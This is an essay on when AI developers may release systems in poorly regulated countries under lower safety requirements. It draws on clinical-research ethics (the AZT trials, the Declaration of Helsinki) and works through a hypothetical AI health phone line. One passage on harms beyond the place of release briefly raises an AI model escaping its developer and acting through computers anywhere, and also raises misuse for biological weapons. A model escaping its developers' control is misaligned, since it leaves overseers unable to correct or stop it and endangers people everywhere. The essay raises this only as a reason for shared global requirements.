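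Better evidence comes from the places a developer passed over. According to the Surfaxin trial documents, some hospitals in the four countries already used surfactant, and the company chose hospitals that did not. A reviewer of the phone line could ask whether its developer considered a district just as short of doctors but with a working regulator, and why it went elsewhere.

The last question is whether the developer tries to end the gap. Zwolinski's builder does nothing wrong by earning a living from fires, but he would if he lobbied against a fire brigade. A company that profits from a shortage of nurses also benefits if the shortage continues, and outsiders can judge its intentions only by its actions. For example, it could train local staff to review answers or give its error records to the health ministry. This test gives weaker evidence than the others, because a company can announce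 a training programme at little expense and still leave callers unprotected for years.

### When the tests conflict

The places with the greatest need often have the weakest rules, so it is hard to tell whether a company chose a country because people there lack doctors or because nobody there can stop it. If a reviewer rejected every release in a weakly regulated country, the people with the fewest alternatives would lose most.

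The company has to record calls and follow up with callers to learn whether the line helps them, and those records are also valuable to the company. Banning them would remove one source of unfair gain, but then nobody would know how often the line fails. The company should instead be allowed to collect the data, on the condition that callers benefit from what it learns.

Paying for safeguards may conflict with closing the gap, because nurses who join the company's line make its callers safer immediately but are then unavailable to staff a public line.

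When the answers conflict, the question about affordable safeguards should usually count for most. For example, one hypothetical company chose its district because approval at home would have taken three years, but it spends most of its income there on nurses and corrects errors quickly. Another chose its district purely out of concern for the people there, but leaves out nurses it could easily afford. The first company has the worse motive, so a reviewer has reason to check its claims more carefully. But the second gives its callers more dangerous advice, and it could stop doing so without giving up the service.

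A developer can also pass all five tests and still have an unacceptable product. A charity that earns nothing, collects no data and has spent all it can on safeguards is probably not exploiting anyone. It still should not release its phone line if the line delays emergency care more often than it speeds it up.

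## Who may accept a lower requirement for other people

The company that runs the phone line may answer its critics by pointing out that its callers agreed to the terms of service, a district meeting welcomed the line, and the health ministry signed a contract. If the people affected by the service think it is good enough, it is not obvious why a reviewer in another country should overrule them.

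### The charge of ethical imperialism

Edward Mbidde, the Ugandan committee chairman who defended the AZT trials, called this kind of overruling "ethical imperialism". David Ho, one of the two specialists who left the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s board over the dispute, repeated the phrase in his *Time* essay. Ho thought that insisting from abroad on the full AZT regimen, which African countries could not afford, would only delay the fight against the virus. That delay would not have harmed the critics themselves.

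The charge combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about authority. People in Kampala know better than people in Washington how late women come to a clinic and whether the clinic can give a drip. American officials relied on the claim about knowledge in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* when they asked critics to learn about local factors.

The claim about authority is that even well-informed outsiders have no right to decide. Fawzi and Msamanga made this claim in *HIV Prevention Trials Ethical* to defend their vitamin trial in Tanzania, which Public Citizen had called unethical. Two Tanzanian committees and one at Harvard had approved the trial. Fawzi and Msamanga regretted that Public Citizen thought it knew better than these committees what was ethical for women with HIV.

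But researchers in the host countries disagreed with one another. In *Trials in Developing Countries*, Phanuphak (1998), an AIDS specialist in Bangkok who ran trials with foreign partners, wrote that a placebo might be justified if there was good reason to doubt that a treatment proven elsewhere would work in local patients, but that some women in the trial should then also get the full treatment. The Thai short-course trial gave no women the full treatment. If the short course had failed, he wrote, nothing would have been gained for the newborns who died. He also reported that staff persuaded many women who came early in pregnancy to join a short-course study meant for women who came late, without telling them the full benefit of the ACTG 076 regimen.

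Phanuphak also used the word "imperialism", but to describe foreign sponsoring agencies that analyse the data at home, withhold some of it from the host institution and take first authorship. He thought critics abroad helped local researchers bargain, because companies knew someone was watching. In Ivory Coast, according to the memo that Public Citizen quoted, some physicians were also uneasy about the placebo. An outsider who criticised these trials was therefore taking one side in a local disagreement.

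Angell had answered the charge in a 1988 editorial, "Ethical Imperialism?", which called for "an irreducible set of ethical standards" to protect participants everywhere. Christakis, in *The Distinction Between Ethical Pluralism and Ethical Relativism*, quotes its central claim, that local custom or law "cannot justify abuses of certain fundamental rights". One of these is the right of self-determination, on which informed consent rests. This is a good answer because the imperialism charge relies on people's right to decide for themselves, and a Ugandan woman has that right against her own country's officials as well as against Americans.

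In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, Angell applied the point to the Ugandan tuberculosis trial. A Ugandan national committee had approved the trial and the participants had consented. This supported the journal's decision to publish, but the editors still had some misgivings. Angell preferred to check a trial against existing codes as well, because the pressures of a particular study cannot influence them.

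Christakis objects that the focus on individual consent is Western. The Kongo of Lower Zaire, for example, define a person partly by relations to others, so a family's agreement may matter as much as the patient's. His protocol still limits what researchers may do. The host country's standard always prevails if it is stricter. Researchers whose own community considers a study unethical may go ahead only if the two sides settle the dispute in fair negotiations. Their agreement then counts as ethical, even if it departs from international codes.

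This is an attempt to avoid the choice Macklin describes between imposing American rules and accepting "virtually any standard a country desires". It depends heavily on who negotiates. Christakis himself mentions an AIDS vaccine trial in Zaire in the 1980s. A source close to the researchers told the *New York Times* that official permission was easier to get there than in France. Most of the participants later turned out to be minors.

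### What the Declaration of Helsinki allows

The Declaration of Helsinki (World Medical Association, 2024) requires researchers to consider the ethical and legal standards of both the country where the research originated and the country where it takes place. But no national or international requirement should "reduce or eliminate any of the protections" in the declaration (paragraph 10). Paragraph 23 places the same limit on ethics committees, which must also know the local circumstances and be independent enough to resist pressure from sponsors. Committees in both the sponsoring and the host country must approve international research, so neither can accept it alone.

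A host country can therefore add protections but cannot remove them. If the declaration covered the phone line, the health ministry could require nurses even if the company's home regulator did not. But the ministry could not waive the callers' right to know that no human reads the answers.

The imperialism charge is stronger against some of these protections than others. A country's poverty is no reason to mislead patients or to deny them the chance to refuse. But paragraph 33, which would forbid the AZT placebo groups, also restricts which comparisons a trial can make, and local conditions affect which comparison would be useful to a health ministry with little money. For an AI release, a reviewer can reasonably treat honesty, freedom to refuse and compensation for injuries as fixed, and give local people more say over how much risk a given benefit is worth.

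Local people may also ask for more safety than outsiders do. Ramlal (2025), in *Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies*, argues that wealthy countries have had too much influence over what counts as AI safety. He wants safety rules to cover job losses in call centres, foreign control of local data, and systems that misread Caribbean Creole languages, and he does not ask for weaker requirements.

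### What a user can accept

A caller can accept a risk to herself if she knows about it, understands it and has a real chance to refuse. Terms of service rarely meet these conditions. A caller who cannot read the terms may press a key to skip them, and the company then records her consent even though she mistakenly thinks a nurse is listening.

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. The Declaration of Helsinki requires them to explain a study in plain language, make sure that the person has understood, and have a witness if she cannot consent in writing. The company could play a short recording in the caller's language explaining that a computer gives the answers, that no nurse hears the call, and that of every 20 callers with an emergency, five do not reach hospital in time. It could then ask the caller to repeat the main point. A woman who is bleeding has no time for this, so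 the company would have to do it earlier, perhaps when she registers at an antenatal clinic. It would also have to measure how many callers do not reach hospital in time, because five is so far only its own expectation.

Many callers will ask about someone else, such as a baby with a fever. The declaration allows research on people who cannot consent only if it is likely to benefit them personally or involves minimal risk and burden. A mother cannot judge whether either condition is met unless the company tells her how well the model does with infants.

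The company also remains responsible when a caller consents. Under paragraph 9 of the declaration, researchers remain responsible for protecting participants "even though they have given consent". By the same reasoning, a caller's agreement may permit the company to offer her the line, but it does not excuse the company for leaving out nurses it could afford.

### What a community can accept

Releasing a system can affect people who never use it, for example when it leads to the loss of a planned nurse line. A community can accept such effects through representatives if the people at risk chose those representatives, and if the representatives have enough information and the power to change or refuse the terms. The community's acceptance carries little weight if the company picked the representatives, or if they speak for one group at another's expense. It also cannot replace each person's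 own consent.

Vallely, Shagi and colleagues (2009), in *Microbicides Development Programme*, describe an unusually thorough attempt to consult trial participants in Mwanza, Tanzania. Their trial tested a vaginal gel meant to prevent HIV and enrolled 1,146 women who worked in bars, guesthouses, food stalls and similar places. The women elected representatives for each cluster of workplaces, each of ten city wards and the city as a whole. In workshops they ranked their concerns. They wanted higher allowances, shorter waits, treatment for malaria, and care for their children at the study clinics.

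A separate advisory group of health officials, local providers, charities and two of the elected representatives discussed what standard of care the researchers owed. It concluded that offering the best care in the world, or anything better than the best available locally, would be coercive and unethical, because the researchers could not extend such care to other people or continue it after the trial.

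The people arguing for a local standard were mainly officials and providers, while the women who bore the risk mostly asked for more. The researchers turned down some of the women's requests. For example, they decided they lacked the money and staff to treat children, and both groups accepted this.

The worry about coercion is also doubtful in practice. When a participant had a life-threatening psychosis, the researchers got her care well beyond what other women in the city could expect. Community members said afterwards that the project "truly cared about the women". The worry applies even less to the phone line, because its nurses would help anyone who called. The concern about what happens after the sponsor leaves does apply, and a district should ask the company about it.

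Agreeing on a protection did not guarantee that people received it. The researchers referred women with HIV to a specialist centre that offered free antiretroviral drugs, but fewer than 30% went, even after extra counselling. Vallely and colleagues suspect that stigma and the cost of travel kept them away. A community that accepts the phone line because it refers emergencies to a hospital should therefore be told how many referred callers reach it, and be able to reopen the agreement if few do.

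The timing of the approval is also unclear. Vallely and colleagues write that both groups ratified the care package before the trial began in November 2005, but they date the formation of the officials' group to June 2006. If the 2006 date is right, that group could only comment on a trial already under way. A district is in the same position when a company consults it after launch.

### What a government can accept

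A government can accept a risk for its people if it has the legal authority, staff who can judge the evidence, and the power to withdraw its approval later. It should also have nothing to gain from overlooking the system's faults. Many governments lack the staff, and most have no independent body to oversee AI. Others may benefit from the system's release. For example, a ministry that gets an AI phone line for free can use it to postpone hiring nurses, and the police may want the call records.

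An ethics committee might not correct for this. *Human Rights Research and Ethics Review* (2012) warns that committee members can have conflicts of interest if the state supervises them. The warning concerns research into the state's own abuses, but a committee under a ministry that has already bought the phone line would have a similar problem.

The AI Consult study in Kenya had more official approval than most releases get. Korom and colleagues list approvals from an ethics committee, the national science commission, the Ministry of Health, the Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County. They left out Penda's one clinic outside the county to stay within those approvals.

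However, the five bodies approved a study, while Penda itself decided to give the tool to half of its clinicians, after its staff had audited 100 cases from the earlier version. The ethics committee ruled that patients did not need to give specific consent to the study, because the study did not change the care they would have received during the rollout. In 78% of eligible visits, patients had signed a general form allowing the use of their data, and the researchers excluded the other visits. But Penda had assigned the tool to clinicians rather than to patients, so a patient who refused to share her data could apparently still see a clinician who used the tool.

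OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and helped analyse it. One author was affiliated with Nairobi County, one of the approving bodies. This affiliation is not improper in itself, but a reviewer should ask whether the author had any part in the county's decision. These gaps mattered less at Penda because a clinical officer made every treatment decision. If the company behind the phone line produces a similar list of approvals, the reviewer should check whether any covers the service itself.

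### Prior informed consent under the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty adopted in 1998 and in force since 2004, already gives governments a procedure for deciding whether to accept dangerous products from abroad. It covers pesticides and industrial chemicals that some countries have banned or severely restricted.

1. Countries in at least two regions of the world report that they have banned or severely restricted a chemical for health or environmental reasons. A developing country can also propose a pesticide that is causing harm under its own conditions of use.
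2. A committee of experts reviews the evidence, and the member countries decide by consensus whether to list the chemical.
3. Every member receives a document explaining the hazards and has nine months to allow imports, refuse them or set conditions.
4. Exporting countries must make their own companies respect these decisions.

A country that refuses imports of a chemical must also stop producing it for its own market, so it cannot use the procedure just to protect local manufacturers.

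An equivalent list for AI should name uses, such as medical triage without a clinician, rather than models, because the same model can be harmless for translating menus and dangerous for judging chest pain. A major update should also require a new decision, since a developer may update a model every few weeks, while a chemical stays the same. The explanatory document could be a safety case rewritten for the importing country, with error rates in that country's languages and a list of the protections that the original case assumed.

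Enforcement would have to rely on the developer's home country even more than it does for chemicals, because a phone line run from foreign servers never passes through customs. This could work while the developer runs the model itself, but it would fail once the developer published the weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

The procedure also needs a rule for governments that do not answer. Treating silence as consent gives the least protection to the countries with the fewest experts, while treating it as refusal may make people wait for something that would help them. Suppose the phone line would have 100,000 callers a year, 2,000 of them with emergencies. If it works as the company expects, a nine-month wait means that 225 fewer people with emergencies reach hospital in time. If the line gets only 11 of every 20 to hospital in time, compared with 12 without it, the same wait means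 that 75 more do. A sensible default might be to allow only a small trial until the government decides.

Such a treaty would share two weaknesses with the chemicals treaty. Because listing requires consensus, a few countries have repeatedly kept chrysotile asbestos off the list. The chemicals treaty also requires only the state's consent, so a farm worker who sprays a listed pesticide has no say under it, and neither would a caller under an AI version.

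### Harm to people outside the place of release

Users, communities and governments can accept risks only for themselves or for the people they represent, not for people elsewhere.

Suppose a country with 1% of the world's population is offered a powerful model without safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. Its government expects better medical advice from the model to save 100 lives a year. The model also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 10 million people around the world, or an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If the victims are spread evenly, ten of those deaths fall within the country. The country therefore gains a net 90 lives a year, while the world as a whole loses 900. The government's acceptance would not justify the release, even if the government were honest, expert and democratically elected.

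Unlike requirements against local harm, requirements against large-scale misuse cannot depend on where a developer releases a model, because someone planning an attack can connect to the least protected version from another country, or copy the weights if they are public. The same applies to loss of control, because a model that escaped its developer could act through computers anywhere. A developer may use fewer safeguards for a small model that could not help with an attack, but that depends on what the model can do and holds wherever the developer releases it.

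Outsiders who insist on these requirements are not guilty of imperialism, because they would be among the victims. But people in the district with the phone line are equally exposed to models released in California, so they have an equal claim to help set the shared requirements. Christakis complained that international bodies on research ethics tend to reflect who holds power in the world. Ramlal wants international agreements on AI to guarantee a place for regions that have been left out.

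Some harms fall only partly on the country that accepts the lower requirement. If the phone line recommends antibiotics too readily, callers bear the side effects, but resistant bacteria can spread across the border. Under the conditions above, the ministry may accept the side effects on its citizens' behalf, but it has no authority to accept resistant infections on behalf of neighbouring countries.

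## Conditions to attach when a requirement is relaxed

Even if the district and the health ministry have properly accepted the phone line, and its risks fall only on people they represent, the line still has no clinician. The company can replace the protection a clinician would provide, make the model safer, narrow what the model may do, release it at a higher risk with compensation and a time limit, or not release it.

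Replacing the clinician, improving the model and narrowing its job can all keep expected harm below the usual safety threshold. The company should consider a higher-risk release, which would exceed that threshold, only after trying these three options.

### Replacing the missing protection

A remote nurse line can replace a local clinician. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement at PROMPTS, a Kenyan text-message service. Software answered about 86% of questions and passed the rest to trained staff, who were on duty day and night and replied to urgent messages within a minute.

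This costs far less than having someone read every answer, but a nurse can correct only the answers the software sends her. Suppose 1 answer in 100 is dangerous, the software sends 90% of the dangerous ones to nurses, and the nurses correct 90% of those. Then 81% of dangerous answers are corrected, just enough to meet the threshold of 1 in 500. If the software sends only 73%, about 66% are corrected, and about 1 answer in 290 is still dangerous. The nurses must also correct most of the dangerous answers they see. If they corrected only 42%, the share that clinical officers stopped in the Kenyan study by Agweyu and colleagues, the line would miss the threshold even if the software sent them every dangerous answer.

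Callers may also ignore good advice. Vatsa and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 40 Kenyan health facilities, half of which offered PROMPTS. Women at the facilities that offered it knew slightly more about pregnancy and were slightly better prepared for birth, but the trial found no significant effect on whether they sought care for danger signs. The trial relied on what the women reported and was too small to measure effects on health. The company should therefore count how many emergencies reach hospital rather than how many calls its nurses answer.

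A missing regulator is harder to replace. *Legally Mandated Pre-Deployment Evaluations* (Gitau, 2025), a Kenyan law dissertation, proposes that African countries require developers to test medical AI for local risks before release, and that governments verify the results. But a test before release cannot reveal a fault introduced by a later update, so somebody also needs the power to stop the service. If no public body can do this, the company could give the district hospital that power by contract. The arrangement would fail if the hospital depended on the company's money and was afraid to stop the service.

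Replacement is usually the best choice when suitable staff exist and the company can afford them. A company that leaves them out anyway is likely to fail the tests for exploitation.

### Making the system itself safer

Improving the model is the better choice when nobody will be able to supervise its use, as with published weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the release version solved 81%. Moonshot published the weights in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

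The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3% of the tasks. They probably also made the model less useful to people who look for flaws in order to fix them.

Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do, and by its count a rival open model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7%. By that comparison, the release gave attackers little they did not already have. But under this approach, the least careful developer sets the limit for everyone else. If DeepSeek had published a model that scored 95%, Moonshot could have skipped the cuts.

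For a health service, making the model safer may mean fixing how it handles a language. *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems* reports that tests in a single language missed several kinds of serious error, and that the models' confidence did not reliably signal them. Translating through another language restored performance, but in the part of the study that followed real clinical work, doctors had to edit 98.7% of the records, so a fix that works on a test may still leave much for a human to correct.

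### Safety gates that a good average cannot offset

A developer can also improve a model's average score while leaving its most dangerous fault in place. To prevent this, *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes *safety gates*, tests that a system must pass separately, so that a high score on one cannot make up for failing another. Hussein gives the example of an imagined service that follows up with Somali-speaking patients after surgery. If the service misses a warning sign that clinicians had classed as critical, it cannot launch, however well it does on average.

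Voice services need a separate gate for each step where a call can go wrong. The system must hear the symptom correctly, preserve its meaning, give advice that suits local care, and recognise danger and reach a human who can help. The caller must then understand the advice and be able to act on it. If each of these five steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five work in only 77% of calls. Reporting only the 95% average would hide failures in almost a quarter of calls.

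Hussein presents the framework as untested and sets no universal pass marks. A company that set its own marks could make a gate easy to pass by testing only a few cases. If the gate allows no missed warning signs, a model that misses 1 in 100 has an 82% chance of passing a test with 20 cases but only a 5% chance with 300. Whoever sets the gate should therefore also set the number of cases for each language the service will use.

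### Narrowing what the system may do

Narrowing the topics a system handles is inexpensive and quick. *SAFE AI*, a guide for humanitarian organisations (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), recommends limiting chatbots for people in a crisis to low-risk topics such as office hours. On more sensitive topics, the chatbot should send fixed, expert-checked text. For high-risk topics such as mental health advice, the guide recommends avoiding generated answers and offering an alternative without AI.

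Restricting what the model may say also reduces its benefit. A phone line that gave only clinic opening hours would probably get no more emergencies to hospital than no line at all. The company could instead let the model tell callers to go to hospital and forbid only the most dangerous kind of answer, which is telling them they can safely wait. This would cause more unnecessary journeys, and some callers might assume they are safe if the model doesn't tell them to go.

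Narrowing a model's permitted tasks works best when the useful and dangerous tasks are easy to separate. It fails if the model performs a forbidden task when a user asks for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* recommends listing the permitted and prohibited outputs, but warns that restrictions written into a model's instructions do not prove that its errors are gone. The company should have testers try to get forbidden answers in the callers' own language. It should also check what happens after a refusal, because a caller whom the model turns away needs an alternative. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* makes a similar point about patients, whose right to refuse AI means little without one.

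### Releasing at higher risk, with conditions

Suppose no available nurse speaks the callers' language, the model is as safe as the company can make it, and restricting its use further would remove most of the benefit. The company proposes to accept 1 dangerous answer in 250, instead of 1 in 500, for one year. This can be justified only if the model still benefits callers by the margin the company requires in other deployments.

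Paragraph 37 of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki suggests a condition for relaxing a requirement. It lets doctors try an unproven treatment on a patient who cannot join a trial, but forbids them to use this exception to avoid the protections for research participants. The company could not easily claim a similar exception for 100,000 callers, because it could open the phone line district by district and run a proper trial. If it called the release a "pilot" to avoid review by an ethics committee, it would be doing what the paragraph forbids.

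Under paragraph 34, sponsors and researchers must arrange before a trial starts for participants who still need the treatment afterward to keep getting it, if the trial shows it is beneficial and reasonably safe. The sponsor, the health system or the government may provide it. Participants must hear about the arrangements before they consent, and only an ethics committee can approve an exception.

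The company should first agree to monitoring and a stopping rule. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* (Changaris and Niameh, 2026) recommends deciding in advance what level of error will trigger an urgent review, retraining or suspension. For example, reviewers could read a random 500 of the phone line's 7,000 answers each week. If the rate of dangerous answers were at the agreed limit, they would expect to find two in the sample. The table gives the chance that one week's sample triggers each of two possible rules.

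| True rate of dangerous answers | Urgent review at 5 or more | Suspension at 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250 (the agreed limit) | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 56% | 24% |
| 1 in 50 | 97% | 87% |

If a service were at its limit, the suspension rule would stop it only about once in four years. The rule would usually catch a fivefold rise within a week, but it would take about a month, on average, to catch a rise to 1 in 100, so the company also needs the lower trigger for a review. Sampling cannot help callers who have already received bad advice, so it does not replace a nurse.

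Someone must then act on what the reviewers find. McElhinney and colleagues want staff to log a suspected incident without waiting to be certain. If the use is high-risk, they want staff to report it within 24 hours to a named person who has the power to suspend the system. That person should protect the people affected before investigating the cause.

The next condition is that the company compensate injured callers. Paragraph 15 of the declaration requires compensation and treatment for participants harmed by research. At 1,000 answers a day and the agreed limit, the line would give about 1,460 dangerous answers a year. If 1 in 100 of these caused a serious injury and the company paid $10,000 for each injury, it would owe about $150,000. Training local staff to review answers might cost $60,000 a year and prevent half of the injuries, which would save the company money. If it paid only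 $2,000 per injury, the training would cost more than it saved. Low compensation therefore leaves injured callers with little and removes a financial reason to prevent more injuries. The company should set the money aside before the launch, in case it goes bankrupt, and should not make callers prove fault when it holds the only recording of the call.

The last condition is that permission to run the line should lapse at the end of the year unless the results justify renewing it. If the line has helped, somebody must already have agreed to pay for the next few years, as paragraph 34 would require after a trial. If it has done harm, the company should close it and tell callers where else to go. A new operator may want to take over a useful line, so the contract should also cover handing over the records and documentation, as McElhinney and colleagues advise for any AI supplier.

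Relaxing a requirement with conditions attached fails mainly when nobody enforces the conditions. It also cannot be used for published weights, since a developer cannot suspend copies it does not control.

### Easing paperwork for underfunded clinics

Such conditions can be too expensive for a small organisation. McElhinney and colleagues cite industry estimates of £100,000 to £150,000 for one thorough outside assessment, which most humanitarian organisations could not afford alone.

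Changaris and Niameh propose *proportional safeguards* for American clinics that serve poor or rural patients. These clinics would retain the core protections, including clinician review, transparency and awareness of bias, but could keep simpler records, phase in audits and share resources with others. Changaris and Niameh argue that without such relief, accountability rules could confine AI to wealthy health systems. Similarly, Brenner and colleagues would not expect a solo therapist to match the audits of a large health system.

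This is a good argument for less paperwork, but not for a phone line without nurses, because clinician review is one of the protections the clinics would keep. Paperwork can be hard to separate from protection, since without an incident log nobody can tell whether a service is getting worse. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* offers a reasonable minimum for small organisations: someone must be accountable for the system, and patients must know about it, have a say in it, and be able to challenge it and have it reviewed. Regional networks could share the technical work, but each clinic would stay responsible for its own decisions.

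*Governing Generative AI for Healthy Ageing* adds a useful condition for services with little money. They may keep simpler logs and have humans review the system only periodically, but they must also restrict the kinds of output they use, so that they take fewer risks when they check less.

Relief from a requirement should depend on how much money the organisation has, not on how poor its patients are. If a large developer supplies a rural clinic, the clinic may deserve simpler forms, but the developer can still pay for the full assessment.

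### Not releasing

If the line reached 100,000 callers a year and worked as the company expects, withholding it would result in about 300 fewer emergencies reaching hospital in time. That is a serious loss, so the company should refuse only for a good reason. It has one if the likely harm is too large for the benefit, if much of the harm would fall on people elsewhere, or if nobody could detect a failure and stop the service.

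McElhinney and colleagues call this "responsible refusal" and consider it legitimate at any stage, including after launch. Refusal can still fail the people it is meant to protect, because they may turn to a general chatbot with fewer safeguards or the company may never reconsider. The company should therefore publish what would change its mind, such as a nurse service in the callers' language, and could meanwhile pay for a printed list of danger signs.

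### Signs that the conditions are failing

A pilot that never ends is one of the most common failures. The company extends it before the results are in, and the number of callers grows while the service is still officially on trial. Another sign is that nobody has budgeted for either closing the line or running it permanently. A reviewer can ask when the next decision is due, who will make it, and what result would end the service. If the company cannot answer, the pilot has no effective time limit.

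A second warning sign is a month with no reported incidents. At the agreed limit, the phone line would give about 120 dangerous answers a month. If callers reported even 5% of them, the company would receive six reports, and a month without any would be very unlikely. McElhinney and colleagues advise scrutinizing a record with no problems when a high-risk system works in a complex setting. The reviewer can test the reporting system by having someone make a complaint in the local language and timing how long the complaint takes to reach a person who can suspend the line.

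Companies can also pass liability to the clinicians who use their tools. *Regulating the drafting fiction* examines official guidance on AI scribes, which write up medical consultations. The guidance treats each note as a draft until a clinician approves it, but often doesn't define what checking involves or provide time for it. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* adds that such tools may reduce the writing clinicians do but expose them to more liability, because they must approve text that is plausible but imperfect.

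The same could happen on the phone line. If the software passes 140 answers a day to one nurse and each takes three minutes to check, she needs seven hours. If the number doubles and the company hires nobody, she has 90 seconds for each. If she approves answers within a few seconds or almost never changes one, that suggests she is no longer really checking. The contract should guarantee her enough time, let her refuse work she cannot check properly, and make the company pay when an error gets past her.

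## Two releases judged step by step

Both cases below are invented, as are all their numbers except those with a named source. The first is a phone health service much like the company's line. The second is a general chatbot that a developer launches in a new language.

### A phone health service

In a poor rural district, 10,000 people each call an AI health service once, and 500 of them need urgent care. Without the service, 200 of the 500 would reach a clinic. The AI refers 425 of the 500 to a clinic, and 60% of those can travel, so 255 reach one. It wrongly reassures the other 75, who stay at home, including 30 who would have reached a clinic without the service.

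The company could have nurses take the calls that the software flags as doubtful. They would catch 50 of the 75 emergencies that would otherwise be missed, and 30 of those 50 callers could travel. The nurses would cost $2,000, or $0.20 per call averaged over all 10,000 calls.

| | No service | AI alone | AI with nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies correctly referred | None | 425 | 475 |
| People who reach a clinic | 200 | 255 | 285 |
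| People who go only because of the service | None | 85 | 95 |
| People kept at home who would have gone | None | 30 | 10 |

If the AI is released alone, nobody checks its answers, and no outsider monitors the service, can stop it or has to pay for injuries. This release is still better than the descriptive local standard, which is what callers would otherwise get, because 55 more people reach a clinic. It falls short of the normative local standard if the company or the district can raise $2,000 for the nurses, who would get another 30 people to a clinic at about $67 per person.

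The gain of 55 is also a net figure, with 85 people better off and 30 worse off. If the company requires, at home and abroad, that a service help at least four people for each one it harms, the AI alone fails because it helps 2.8 people for each one it harms, while the AI with nurses passes because it helps 9.5.

Whether leaving out the nurses is exploitation depends on how much the company profits from the service. If its profit is $10,000 a year, it can easily pay for the nurses, so leaving them out takes unfair advantage of its callers. If its profit is only $1,500, the accusation of exploitation is much weaker, and a reviewer should ask whether a donor or the health ministry would pay the remaining $500 of the nurses' cost.

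The company should therefore release the service with nurses, for a limited period, and with monitoring, a stopping rule and compensation. It should not release the AI alone, although a defender of the non-worseness claim would allow that. Before anyone calls, each person with an emergency has a 40% chance of reaching a clinic without the service and a 51% chance with it, so all of them could reasonably agree to it. That argument is weaker if the 30 people are easy to identify in advance, for example because they live near the clinic.

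Hussein's safety gates, if read strictly, face the opposite objection. A gate that allowed no missed emergencies would also block the version with nurses, which misses 25, and 85 fewer people would reach a clinic. A gate is more useful if clinicians list in advance the few warning signs the service must never miss, such as heavy bleeding in pregnancy.

### How well real figures support the verdict

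The AI in this case misses 15% of emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 50 high-risk questions about breathing problems in July 2026. The chatbots recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8%, 16% and 22% of cases, so 15% is realistic for a clearly written question.

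If 60% of the people it refers can travel, the service must miss fewer than a third of emergencies to do more good than harm. At ChatGPT Health's miss rate of about 52%, only 145 people would reach a clinic, fewer than with no service. But Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, obtained that rate from two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a further 128 replies about strokes, meningitis and other textbook emergencies, the system missed none. The company therefore has to test its AI on the emergencies that are common among its own callers, including those that begin mildly and get worse.

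The share of people who can travel matters just as much. If fewer than 47% of the people the AI refers arrive, the AI alone does worse than no service. *Estimating the cost of referral and willingness to pay for referral* reports that 54.2% of children referred by Ugandan community health workers did not complete the referral. At that rate, only 195 callers would arrive with the AI alone and 218 with nurses. Children with danger signs were more likely to complete the referral, so people with real emergencies may arrive more often than this average suggests.

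Malawi's national health hotline, Chipatala cha pa Foni ("health centre by phone"), has had better results. According to VillageReach's *Chipatala cha pa Foni (CCPF)*, 87% of callers whom the hotline had referred reported going, and 33% said they probably would not have gone otherwise. In the invented case, too, a third of those who arrive (85 of 255) would not have gone without the service. The true share in Malawi may be lower, because callers reported their own behaviour to an evaluator. They had also spoken to a person.

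The estimate of $0.20 a call is optimistic. In *Scale Matters*, Larsen-Cooper, Bancroft and colleagues report that the hotline's pilot cost $20,549 in airtime, salaries and allowances for 12,210 calls, or about $1.68 a call. This figure excludes management and publicity, which cost much more. If staff answered every call at that price, the company would pay about $16,800. If they took only 14% of calls, the share that the software at PROMPTS passes to people, the cost would average about $0.24 across all calls.

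The cheaper arrangement works only if the software passes the emergencies it would miss to a nurse. If the AI assigns high confidence to its wrong answers on most of the 75 emergencies it misses, catching them would require nurses on every call. That would cost $16,800, which a company making a $10,000 profit could not afford. The company should measure how many of the missed emergencies reach a nurse before it relies on the cheaper arrangement.

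### If no nurses can be hired

The company may be right that it cannot find nurses. *Scaling up a health and nutrition hotline in Malawi* (Blauvelt, 2018) reports that 45% of the country's health-worker posts were vacant and that the average consultation lasted two minutes.

But in the Malawian pilot, staff with training similar to that of community health workers answered the phone instead of nurses. Software guided them through each call, and nurses from the district hospital supervised them. If such workers catch 25 of the 75 missed emergencies, 270 people reach a clinic, 20 who would have gone stay at home, and the service helps 4.5 people for each one it harms. This version passes the company's test, so the company should release it after checking that the workers do catch errors. That check is needed because the workers whom Abaluck and colleagues studied in Nigeria were only slightly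 better than chance at judging an AI's suggestions.

If no suitable staff exist, leaving them out is no longer exploitation, but the AI alone still fails the company's own test of benefit and harm. The company could forbid the AI to tell anyone that waiting is safe. If 15 of the 30 people then went to the clinic as they had intended, the ratio would rise to 5.7. That would justify a time-limited trial, provided that the clinic could cope with the extra visits. Without this or a similar improvement, the company should not release the service.

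Supporters of the worldwide best standard would object to both versions, because the company knows a nurse would do better and has one at home. Their rule would leave the district with 200 arrivals until it had enough nurses, which could take many years.

### If the company sells the call data

Suppose a data broker pays $0.50 for the record of each call, or $5,000 in all. The company can then hardly say that $2,000 for nurses is too much. It must also justify the sale, because it gets the money while the callers bear the risk that someone learns what they said.

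That risk can be serious. Blauvelt's figures show that about a quarter of relevant calls to the Malawian hotline in the year to May 2018 concerned HIV or sexual and reproductive health. About a fifth of calls came from a borrowed phone, so a record could also link a question about HIV to the phone's owner, who never called.

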